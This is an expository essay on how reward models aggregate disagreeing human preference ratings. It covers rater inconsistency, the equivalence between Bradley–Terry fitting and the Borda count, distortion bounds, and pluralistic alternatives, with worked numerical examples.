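|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
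| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or garbled output | 14% | 24% |

Response length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. When asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and raters disagreed about which response was better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual preferences, not their mistakes.

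Two of the ten causes of disagreement may not reflect different preferences. When a prompt said only "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a kind of database program), raters had to guess what the user wanted. Two raters who guessed differently might agree completely once they were told. Likewise, if one rater notices a false statement and another misses it, they may both want the truth. Clearer instructions and more careful checking would deal with these cases without giving anyone a separate utility function.

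A dataset can also hide differences, because raters can only choose among the responses they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four responses to each. The researchers had chosen three of the responses by hand, two from opposite ends of a scale of values and one from the middle. One scale ran from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and another from security to personal autonomy.

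In all five countries, people's average scores clustered around the middle, but a substantial share fell in each of the four corners. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models. The models' English answers fell almost entirely in the secular, autonomous corner, in a region containing only 41% of people's scores. In 60 to 80% of cases, a set of four answers from one model left out the traditional or the security-minded view. Someone who wanted a religious reply to a question about grief would often have had no way to show that preference.

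The survey probably overstates everyday disagreement, since the researchers picked responses that would divide people. Chance also spreads the scores out. If the prompts were evenly split between the two scales, each person's score on a scale was an average of about seven choices at most. Even if everyone had picked at random among the three responses, the scores, which run from 0 to 1, would have had a standard deviation of about 0.15.

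Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked a model to write several deliberately different responses at once, so that the ratings would show more of the real variety in people's preferences. The resulting dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the same five countries. At least ten people rated the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how raters differ on the same prompt.

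### How repeated questions separate noise from lasting difference

Suppose half of a group chooses response A and half chooses response B. The two halves may have firm, opposite preferences, or nobody may care and everyone may be picking at random. We can't tell these cases apart by asking each person once, but we can by asking the same people again.

Let p_i be the chance that person i picks A whenever we ask. If we ask that person twice, the answers differ with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i). If we ask two people drawn at random from a large group, their answers differ with probability 2m(1 − m), where m is the average of everyone's p_i. Subtracting the average of the first quantity from the second gives

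disagreement between people − disagreement with oneself = 2 × Var(p_i).

The variance on the right measures how much people's lasting tendencies differ. It is zero when everyone has the same tendency, no matter how often they disagree.

| Group | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A half the time | 50% | 50% |
| Half always pick A, half always pick B | 50% | 0% |
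| Half pick A 80% of the time, half pick B 80% of the time | 50% | 32% |

Asking people the same question twice is an imperfect way to measure noise. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which hides noise, and people who change their answer may have changed their mind. Stable differences between people may also not be differences in values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each would give the same answers a month later, but they might agree if asked about information and support separately.

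### How consistent are raters with themselves?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest. Participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

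These numbers are rough because they come from ten people, but they show why disagreement alone is weak evidence that people have different lasting preferences. Suppose every rater has the same lasting preference and departs from it one time in five, which would make people change their answers 32% of the time. Four such raters would all pick the same response only 0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴ = 41% of the time. They would therefore disagree on 59% of pairs, more than the 39% in MultiPref, although that figure leaves out mild disagreements. We can't separate lasting differences from inconsistency in either study. In the retest, only one person judged each pair, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used datasets rarely have a rater judge the same response twice.

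Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings don't express a preference. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for the responses of 21 language models, they found 136 cases in which the same rater gave scores at least 15 points apart, out of 100, after nearly identical prompts. Some of these differences may be reasonable, because the responses were identical in only 65 of the cases. In the 44 of those where the model was also the same, the scores differed by 35 points on average. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

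The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases, all about greetings, thanks or simple facts, reflected no real preference. They classed another 14 as opinions formed on the spot, including one where a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received scores of 87 and 54. They examined only inconsistent ratings, so the 44 cases can't be used to estimate how common inconsistency is. Their overall inconsistency rates for PRISM also conflict. The Main results give 20% of similar pairs, while an appendix gives 55% using the same cut-off for similarity. Inconsistent ratings of greetings are also weak evidence that people lack settled views on religion or on how long an answer should be.

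The paper's best-known findings come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). According to the paper's abstract, filtering out the most inconsistent raters "flips majority harm classifications for 18.6% of prompts" and moves mean ratings by over 13 points, but the detailed results support smaller effects.

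Ghafouri and colleagues divided the raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half. They repeatedly drew panels of five and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%, but nobody would filter out both halves. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves' average ratings. Because the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall average by half that gap, or between 6 and 7 points.

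The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem, because it doesn't use repeated questions. It takes the variance of a person's scores for prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, and divides it by the variance we would expect for a random set of that person's scores. But the prompts on a theme can range from harmless to dangerous, so someone who carefully tells them apart counts as less consistent than someone who scores them all at 90. The less consistent half gave lower harm ratings on average, which may only mean that they didn't rate every prompt on an alarming subject as harmful.

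A test with reworded prompts is more convincing. PluriHarms contains three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to be the same request in different words. The two scores a person gave to a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Most raters therefore have fairly stable views about these requests, but a sizeable minority of ratings depend heavily on the wording.

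Raters' reading habits also suggest that some disagreement is indecision. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that people who went back and forth between two responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with other raters.

Other evidence suggests that part of the disagreement lasts. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said mattered to them with the scores they later gave to 29,347 responses. People who said they cared about a quality favoured models that other participants saw as strong on it, a match that noise alone would not produce. The match disappeared when Chen and Zheng measured the same qualities by features of the text, so people's stated priorities are a poor guide to the wording they will like.

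Li and colleagues found that AI models predicted harm ratings better when adapted to the individual rater, which again is possible only if raters are somewhat consistent. Some of the gain could come from people using the scale differently, as they do in surveys of well-being. Demographic and psychological traits helped much less. On their own, they explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed the traits to interact. Education and politics, like nationality, are poor predictors of an individual's answers.

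### Where people agree

In PluriHarms, people disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the harm range, and less about plainly harmless or plainly dangerous ones. One divisive prompt asked which objects academic studies most often record in cases of self-harm. Li and colleagues deliberately took 64% of their prompts from the middle three of eleven harm levels, so people probably agree more often about the requests AI systems ordinarily get than about these.

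People also broadly agree that a correct answer is better than a wrong one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a rater's judgement of whether a response was correct almost perfectly matched their judgement of its overall quality. Lasting disagreements are more likely to be about length and layout, borderline requests and how to refuse them, and how far an answer should reflect religious or traditional values.

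Many of these disagreements are about how much of one good thing to give up for another. Nearly everyone would like an answer to be both thorough and quick to read, just as they would like to avoid both pain and anxiety. The 356-word answer about necklaces is more detailed than the 53-word one but takes longer to read, so a rater who values both detail and speed has to decide which matters more.

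## What does a single reward model learn when its raters disagree?

A reward model can't match the preferences of both a rater who prefers the long answer about necklaces and one who prefers the short answer. Developers rarely decide explicitly how to settle such conflicts, but the standard way of fitting the scores settles them anyway. When each response can have any score, this method ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century.

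### Why one Bradley–Terry model can't describe a mixed group

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers response y to response z is

P(y ≻ z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here r(y) is the score of y, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73.1%, and a gap of 3 gives 95.3%. Developers fit the scores by minimising the sum of log(1 + e^(−gap)) over all the comparisons, where the gap is the preferred response's score minus the other's. This chooses the scores that make the raters' choices most likely.

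Because score gaps add up, the Bradley–Terry model allows only certain combinations of probabilities. Suppose half the raters score responses A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half don't care and choose at random. Each half fits the model perfectly. Together, they prefer A to B 69.0% of the time, and B to C equally often. A single Bradley–Terry model that matched those two probabilities would predict that they prefer A to C 83.3% of the time, but the actual figure is 74.1%, because the indifferent half still picks A over C only half the time. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove the general result that one Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a mixture of them.

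The best single model for these raters is wrong about every pair.

| Comparison | Raters' actual choices | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 69.0% | 65.2% |
| B over C | 69.0% | 65.2% |
| A over C | 74.1% | 77.9% |

### The fitted scores follow the Borda ranking

The errors in the table cancel out. If we pick A's opponent at random from B and C, A wins 71.6% of the time in both columns. This holds for any group of raters, as long as the developer has unlimited comparisons and can give each response whatever score fits best.

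To see why, consider how the quantity being minimised changes as we raise r(y) slightly. Its slope is proportional to the average, over randomly drawn alternatives z, of

σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z),

which is the predicted chance that y wins minus the actual chance. At the best fit the slope is zero, so

E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z))] = E_z[P(y ≻ z)],

where E_z means the average over alternatives. The right-hand side is y's Borda score, the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers y to a randomly drawn alternative. The left-hand side rises with r(y) and doesn't depend on y in any other way. A response with a higher Borda score therefore always has a higher fitted score, and the two rankings are identical.

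Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the rule for elections. If people always choose the response they like better and every alternative is equally likely, ranking by Borda score is the same as giving points for each place in people's rankings, which fails Arrow's independence condition.

The result is much older than language models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, but all four assumed that the results came from a single set of scores. Lowell Bruce Anderson and others stated the link to Borda's rule in 2009.

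Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the Borda result to AI training in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. If every rater always prefers one response, the score that best fits the comparisons is infinite. They therefore add a small penalty for large scores, and prove that the scores still rank responses by Borda count. Shirali and colleagues prove a matching result for direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

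Borda's rule favours compromises. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally large groups of raters judge summaries of different lengths.

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Raters prefer the medium summary to each of the others 50.3% of the time and split evenly between short and long, so the medium one gets the highest score although its average utility is the lowest. The margin is tiny, but the example shows why critics of Borda's rule say it rewards bland options. A defender could answer that an option few people strongly dislike is often a sensible choice for a group.

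Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If a rater's favourite response has one serious rival, the rater can lower the rival's Borda score by rejecting it in every comparison, even against responses they like less.

### How the sampled alternatives change the ranking

A Borda score is an average over alternatives, so it depends on which alternatives the developer samples. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups.

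| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Q | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Raters prefer Q to P 50.2% of the time, P to R 57.5% of the time, and Q to R 52.0% of the time. If R makes up 2% of the sampled responses and P and Q share the rest equally, Q has the higher Borda score. If R's share rises to 4%, P has the higher score, although nobody's preferences have changed. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not change this result, since the calculation already assumes an unlimited number.

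Developers usually get these alternatives from a language model, and Halpern and colleagues note that such models often express one answer in many slightly different ways. Including two paraphrases of R instead of one could double its share. The ranking of P and Q would then depend on how often the model repeated an answer.

Shirali and colleagues also tested this on a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated the utilities of the four answers for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The third answer had the highest Borda score, but the last, "not at all likely", had the highest average utility. Changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative also changed which one came first. The test shows that realistic patterns of opinion can produce these reversals, but it is artificial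 because people were describing their own plans, not choosing an answer for everyone.

### A small gain can outvote a large loss

The fitted scores and average utility can disagree even when there are only two responses, so the sampled alternatives can't explain every gap between them. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a group in which most people gain a little from a response and the rest lose a lot. Suppose 70% of raters gain 1 unit of utility from it, compared with the alternative, and 30% lose 3.

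| | Share of raters | Utility | Chance of choosing the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 70% | +1 | 73.1% |
| Minority | 30% | −3 | 4.7% |

Overall, raters choose the response 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 52.6% of the time. To match this rate, the reward model scores the response about 0.10 higher than the alternative. But the response's average utility relative to the alternative is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the group would be better off on average with the alternative.

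If the minority lost 30 instead of 3, the average utility would fall to −8.3. But they already rejected the response 95% of the time, so rejecting it almost every time would only lower the overall rate of choosing it to 51.2%. The score would still be positive, because however large their loss, minority raters can't reject the response more than every time.

The average of −0.2 assumes that different people's units of utility are comparable. When two responses differ by 1 unit, a rater chooses the one they value more 73% of the time, so a unit is close to one just noticeable difference. Adding these units across raters therefore assumes something like Edgeworth's principle. Anyone who rejects that principle can also reject the conclusion that the response is bad for the group.

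Sometimes, though, a rough comparison of users' gains and losses is enough to think that a model has learned the wrong behavior. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This is slightly better for most users, but some low-income students never find out how they could afford college.

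### Decisive raters count for less than they care

Aouad and colleagues also work out how the pooled fit weights different raters. Suppose responses differ only in how detailed they are, and the difference in detail between two responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each rater has a strength s, the utility they get from one extra unit of detail, which is negative if they dislike detail. The strength that the reward model learns is proportional to the average of w(s) × s, where

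w(s) = the average of p(1 − p) over all the comparisons,

and p is the chance that the rater picks the first response in a comparison. The quantity p(1 − p) is 0.25 for someone who might as well toss a coin, 0.197 for someone who picks the first response 73% of the time, and 0.045 at 95%. Raters who waver therefore get a larger weight than raters whose choices are nearly certain. With many features instead of one, the same formula holds as long as the differences are normally distributed.

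| Size of the rater's strength | Weight, w | Influence, w × strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.115 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

As a rater's preference gets stronger, the weight the fit gives it falls towards zero, but the rater's influence is the weight times the strength, which levels off at about 0.4. Someone who cares thirty times as much as another rater has about twice the influence, so Aouad and colleagues overstate the problem when they conclude that in the limit the fit ignores the people who care most. If 70% of raters have a strength of 1 and 30% have a strength of −3, the majority's influence is 0.7 × 0.21, or about 0.14, and the minority's is 0.3 × 0.34, or about 0.10. So the model learns that people like detail, although the average strength is −0.2.

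This is a fault if the more decisive raters have more at stake, because the fit then gives their interests too little weight. But a rater may instead be more decisive because she reads carefully, while another who cares just as much is tired and clicks almost at random. If her choices make her preferences look three times as strong as his, averaging the strengths would give her three times his influence. The pooled fit gives her only about 1.7 times as much, which is closer to treating them equally. The comparisons alone don't show why one rater is more decisive than another.

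Halpern and colleagues report that many developers take a majority vote among the raters on each pair of responses before fitting the scores. The reward model then gets no information about the size of the minority or how much its members care. With enough data, and if each response's score can vary freely, the model ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win.

### A response that everyone likes less can score higher

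If everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred one has the higher Borda score. That guarantee can fail in a real reward model, which can't learn a separate score for each response because it has to score responses it has never seen. In the simplest version, a language model turns each response into a fixed list of numbers, called features, and the reward model learns one weight for each feature. The score is the weighted sum of the features.

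*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single reward model can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the second. This can happen with the Bradley–Terry method and a broad family of similar ones, even when the developer has every rater's complete ranking. In a smaller version of the paper's example, responses differ on two features. Two thirds of the raters weight these features at 1 and 3, one third weight them at −1 and 0, and everyone always chooses the response they like better.

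| Response | Features | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.87 |
| L | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.53 |
| M | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N | (−0.01, 0.005) | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

Everybody prefers N to M, but the fitted weights are about 0.34 and 0.19, so M scores higher. The raters disagree about all the other pairs, and the two weights have to suit those comparisons too. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to spending from a limited budget. When raters disagree, a large gap between two scores increases the loss whichever option scores higher, so the weights can't grow without limit. The best fit uses the budget for the comparisons that affect the total loss most. M and N are so alike that putting them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to it.

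For the same reason, the mistake hardly matters for these two responses. But the model would use the same weights on new responses. A response with features (−2, 1) would be better than M for both groups, by 1 for one group and 2 for the other, but the model would score it about 0.48 below M.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more complicated reward models can still score a response above one that every rater prefers. This can happen when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features, or the output of a small neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width. Their counterexamples need more responses as the model gets more flexible, and they don't show how often a large reward model makes this mistake in practice. Large groups of raters also rarely all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when developers train on a few written principles, treating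 each one as a voter. A response could then score higher than another despite being less helpful and more toxic.

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (October 2026) asked how far a reward must depart from a weighted sum of features to respect raters' shared preferences. The first condition they considered is unanimity. The second is that the scores agree with the majority on every pair whenever the majority's preferences don't form a cycle. They also noted an error in the proof by Ge and colleagues, which can be corrected without changing the result.

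Sometimes no weights can meet these conditions. If three responses have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2, their scores must rise or fall steadily as the feature increases. Only two of the six possible rankings are available, and neither puts the middle response first. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a separate correction to each response's weighted sum, and calculate the smallest total correction that meets both conditions by a chosen margin. With a weight of 1, adding 1.001 to the middle response's score is enough to put it first. If the margin is small enough, the smallest total is zero exactly when the weighted sum can meet the conditions without corrections.

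Each correction belongs to a response in the training data, so the corrections can't help with new responses. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also train the weights so that the weighted sum breaks the conditions less often. On Machine Deliberation, a dataset of real people's preferences, this sum broke them 16.12% less often than one fitted in the usual way, but most of the failures remained.

### From a modest majority to near-uniform output

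Users see the language model's responses, not the reward model's scores, and the last stage of training can greatly enlarge a small difference in score. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive how much. Suppose the model can give one of two responses, and a share p of raters prefer the first. The Bradley–Terry gap between the scores is log(p/(1 − p)). Let β be the strength of the penalty for drifting from the model's earlier behaviour. If the model previously gave the two responses equally often, the best possible policy gives them in the ratio

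(p/(1 − p))^(1/β) to 1.

Slocum and colleagues say that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so the training raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100.

| Raters who prefer the first response | How often the model gives it, β = 0.1 | How often the model gives it, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 52.6% | 74% | 99.997% |
| 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The first row shows the response that helps 70% of people a little and harms the other 30% by a larger amount. The alternative is better on average, but at the lower value of β the model gives it only about three times in 100,000.

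The formula describes a perfectly optimised model, but a real one may be far from that. The model's behaviour before training also matters, since a response it almost never gave may stay rare even if most raters like it.

Near-uniform output is sometimes right. If 80% of raters choose the correct answer to a factual question and 20% choose a wrong one, users should get the correct answer every time. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the majority helps when disagreement is random error. It does more harm when raters hold different views, as in their imagined survey on how to reduce income inequality, where 55% of people would raise the minimum wage and the rest divide among three other policies. A model that recommends the minimum wage 99% of the time makes opinion look far more settled than it is.

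### When the raters agree

If all raters share the same Bradley–Terry scores, a model that can give each response any score will recover them with enough data, up to a constant added to every score. The choice of sampled alternatives then doesn't affect the ranking. The fitted ranking is also correct if raters agree on the order of the responses but some feel more strongly, because the better of two responses is still more likely to beat any given alternative. In that case, though, the sizes of the gaps between scores may be wrong.

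Pooling raters' judgments works well for checking facts, arithmetic or whether a program runs. Halpern and colleagues note that the standard methods have succeeded on tasks where raters largely agree. Random mistakes don't spoil the result if every rater is equally likely to make them.

Even when raters agree, a model built on fixed features may still get some comparisons wrong. Hollender and Kraiczy show that if a developer limits the size of the weights, the best fit can contradict even a single, perfectly consistent rater. With its weights limited, the model captures large differences between responses but gets a small one backwards.

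## Can the average preference be recovered, or replaced by a better target?

The standard fit can favour a response that leaves raters worse off on average. If their comparisons are anonymous, no method can recover the average utility from them, because groups with different average utilities can make exactly the same choices.

### Different averages behind the same choices

In the earlier example, where 70% of raters gain 1 unit from a response and 30% lose 3, raters choose the response 52.6% of the time but lose 0.2 units on average. They would choose it just as often if every rater gained 0.104 units instead. A developer who sees only the choices can't distinguish these two cases, even with unlimited data.

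Halpern and colleagues trace the problem to the curve that turns utility gaps into choices. If the chance of choosing a response rose linearly with the gap, we could recover the average gap from the average chance. But the logistic curve flattens out, so when someone's loss triples, its effect on the win rate grows by much less than a factor of three.

Comparisons can reveal almost nothing about the average preference. Suppose everyone prefers response A to response B by 1 unit, so A wins 73.1% of comparisons. If 1% of people prefer A by 100 units and the rest are indifferent, the average gap is still 1, but A wins only 50.5% of the time. If one person in 10,000 prefers A by 10,000 units, A wins 50.005% of the time. If that person preferred B by the same amount instead, the average would favour B, but the choices would look almost identical. Shirali and colleagues use this construction to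 prove that, for any number of anonymous comparisons fixed in advance, no method is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

### How much can a method lose?

The damage is limited if nobody can care ten thousand times more than anyone else. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1. They measure a method by its distortion, which is the worst-case value, over all possible groups of raters, of

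best achievable average utility / average utility the method achieves.

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the method may achieve only half of what was possible. They also assume that everyone chooses y over z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))), where η measures how strongly differences in utility affect choices.

| η | Chance of choosing the better response when the gap is 1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for Borda |
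|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The third column applies when each rater makes one comparison and there are many possible responses. Its exact value is (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)), or roughly η/2 for large η. The last column is the square of the third. It applies to standard training without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because that training always picks the response with the highest Borda score. For large η, Borda's distortion is at least about η, or twice the best possible.

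An example with η = 5 shows why every method must lose some average utility. Suppose 4.8% of raters value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 95.2% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.02. A gap of 1 is 50 times a gap of 0.02, but it shifts a rater's choice probabilities only about 20 times as much, so A wins half of its comparisons. The other responses also win half of theirs, so the data can't distinguish A from them, although A's average utility is 0.048 and theirs is 0.019. A method that picks at random among many responses will almost always choose one other than A, and A's average utility is 2.53 times as high as that response's.

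This ratio makes the loss look larger than it is. Failing to choose A loses 0.029 units on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 0.5 units to everyone's utility for every response would change nobody's choice and leave the loss at 0.029, but the ratio would fall to 1.06. Interpreting distortion requires a meaningful zero for utility, which comparisons can't provide. Distortion is most useful for ranking methods under the same assumptions.

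The problem gets worse when the training includes a drift penalty. Gölz and colleagues describe a case with three responses in which nearly all the comparisons involve C, but the language model almost never gives C and the penalty stops it from learning to. That leaves A and B, whose scores mostly reflect how often each beats C. Suppose η = 5 and 97.7% of raters value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other 2.3% value B at 1 and the rest at 0. B beats C slightly more often than A does, because the minority strongly prefers B to C. The model therefore learns to give B, although A's average utility is about 8.5 times higher. In a similar example with η = 10, the ratio is over 600.

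This result depends on a large mismatch between the responses raters compare and the responses the model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly standard training can do without such a mismatch. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, returns to this mismatch, and its subtitle calls the standard method "a decent utilitarian aligner". The exponential growth is therefore more a reason to collect comparisons between responses the model might give than a prediction about ordinary training.

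### Assuming that people differ symmetrically

Aouad and colleagues get around the impossibility by assuming that, for any two responses, people's utility gaps are spread symmetrically around the average gap. If the average gap is zero, then for everyone with a gap of +2 there is someone with a gap of −2. The two people's chances of choosing the first response add up to 1, so its overall win rate is 50%. Raising everyone's gap by the same amount pushes the win rate above 50%. The majority therefore always favours the response with the higher average utility.

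Their method, the sign estimator, fits scores to agree with the direction of as many choices as possible. The standard fit tends to give decisive raters too little weight, and the sign estimator avoids this because it doesn't fit the scores to the percentages.

The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. For each one, they gave a language model a real person's answers to a survey of about 500 questions and asked it how likely that person would be to prefer one answer over another. They described each simulated person's preferences with 2,880 weights, so the average across people is a direction in 2,880-dimensional space. The standard fit's estimate was 63° from the true direction and the sign estimator's was 41° away, where 90° would mean no relation. The standard fit ranked 12% of answer pairs differently from the true average, compared with 8% for the sign estimator.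 The sign estimator also did better than a method that used raters' identities to sort them into two, three or five groups.

These simulated preferences were not symmetric, so the method can help even when its assumption is false. But it fails in our 70/30 example, where a small group has a lot to lose, a case the symmetry assumption rules out. Most choices there favour the response that lowers average utility, so the sign estimator ranks that response higher.

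### Asking each rater for more

Like repeated questions, a second comparison from the same rater helps show whether an even split comes from indifference or from strong, opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that when utilities are weighted sums of known features, two comparisons per rater are enough, under mild conditions, to recover the whole mix of rater types. A developer could then maximise the average or some other combination. Asking raters to choose the best of three responses can also work, and the time they take to choose may indicate how strongly they feel.

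Shirali and colleagues propose a more modest use of paired comparisons. They estimate how much people's utility gaps vary and correct the standard fit for it. If m is the average gap and V is the variance of the gaps, then

win rate ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) V,

where σ″ measures how the logistic curve bends. The standard fit leaves out the last term. Including it should help when people's gaps are spread fairly evenly around the average, but in the 70/30 example it raises the estimated gap from 0.10 to 0.17, further from the true −0.2. A variance shows that people differ a lot, but not that the losers lose more than the winners gain.

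If every type of rater judges every pair of responses, the average preference can be recovered exactly. Suppose there are two equally common types, whose utility gaps between the first and second response are +1 and −3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both types choose the first response 3.5% of the time and both choose the second 25.6% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.135, or e^(−2), and −2 is the sum of the two gaps, so the average gap is −1. Under this model, the comparisons on which all types agree are therefore enough to recover the average.

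But such agreement is rare when there are many types. Ten types who all choose at random would agree on average once in 512 comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method of this kind that trains the language model directly must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. To use all the data, a developer would have to train separate reward models.

### Keeping the disagreement

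A developer can represent the disagreement instead of averaging it. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models and give each a weight, so that if 60% of raters prefer one response to another, models with 60% of the weight should prefer it too. They prove that a small set of models can closely match the raters' percentages. The system can then show several answers, let the user choose a model, or pick one at random. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) also learns a set of reward functions, without knowing which group each rater belongs to.

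The models in such a set may not correspond to real groups, because infinitely many mixtures of people would produce the same percentages. Matching the percentages also preserves raters' mistakes, so the approach suits questions of taste much better than questions of fact.

Maximal lotteries don't use scores. Any score puts responses in order, so it can't represent a majority cycle like the one among Ana, Chloe and Dev. A maximal lottery chooses at random, with probabilities set so that no other way of choosing would beat it in more than half of comparisons. Suppose a large group prefers Cardiff to Bangkok by 10 percentage points, Bangkok to Amsterdam by 20, and Amsterdam to Cardiff by 30. Each city's probability is then proportional to the margin between the other two, so Cardiff gets 1/3, Bangkok 1/2 and Amsterdam 1/6.

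Developers can train a language model towards such a lottery by having it compete against versions of itself, which is called Nash learning from human feedback. Gölz and colleagues prove that this technique achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee. The lottery wins at least half of its comparisons against every rival, including the response with the highest average utility. When utilities lie between 0 and 1, this means that the highest average utility is at most about η/2 times the lottery's. The bound holds however the developer samples the comparisons. It also holds with a drift penalty, if we compare the model with others that drift no further.

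The lottery has the best worst-case guarantee, but it may not give the best result in every case. If one response beats all the others, the lottery always picks it, so in the 70/30 example it makes the same mistake as the standard fit. When there is a cycle, two users who ask the same question may get different answers by chance.

A smaller change stops paraphrases from swaying the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a version of the standard fit that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, although the developer still has to decide what counts as a near-duplicate.

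### Is the average the right target?

Recovering the average preference is useful only if the average is worth having. One argument that it is starts from the fact that the zero point of each person's utilities is arbitrary. For example, adding 10 to all of Ana's utilities doesn't change the preferences they represent.

| Response | Ana | Ben | Sum | Lower of the two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
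| P | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Q | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| P, after adding 10 for Ana | 13 | 2 | 15 | 2 | 26 |
| Q, after adding 10 for Ana | 11 | 3 | 14 | 3 | 33 |

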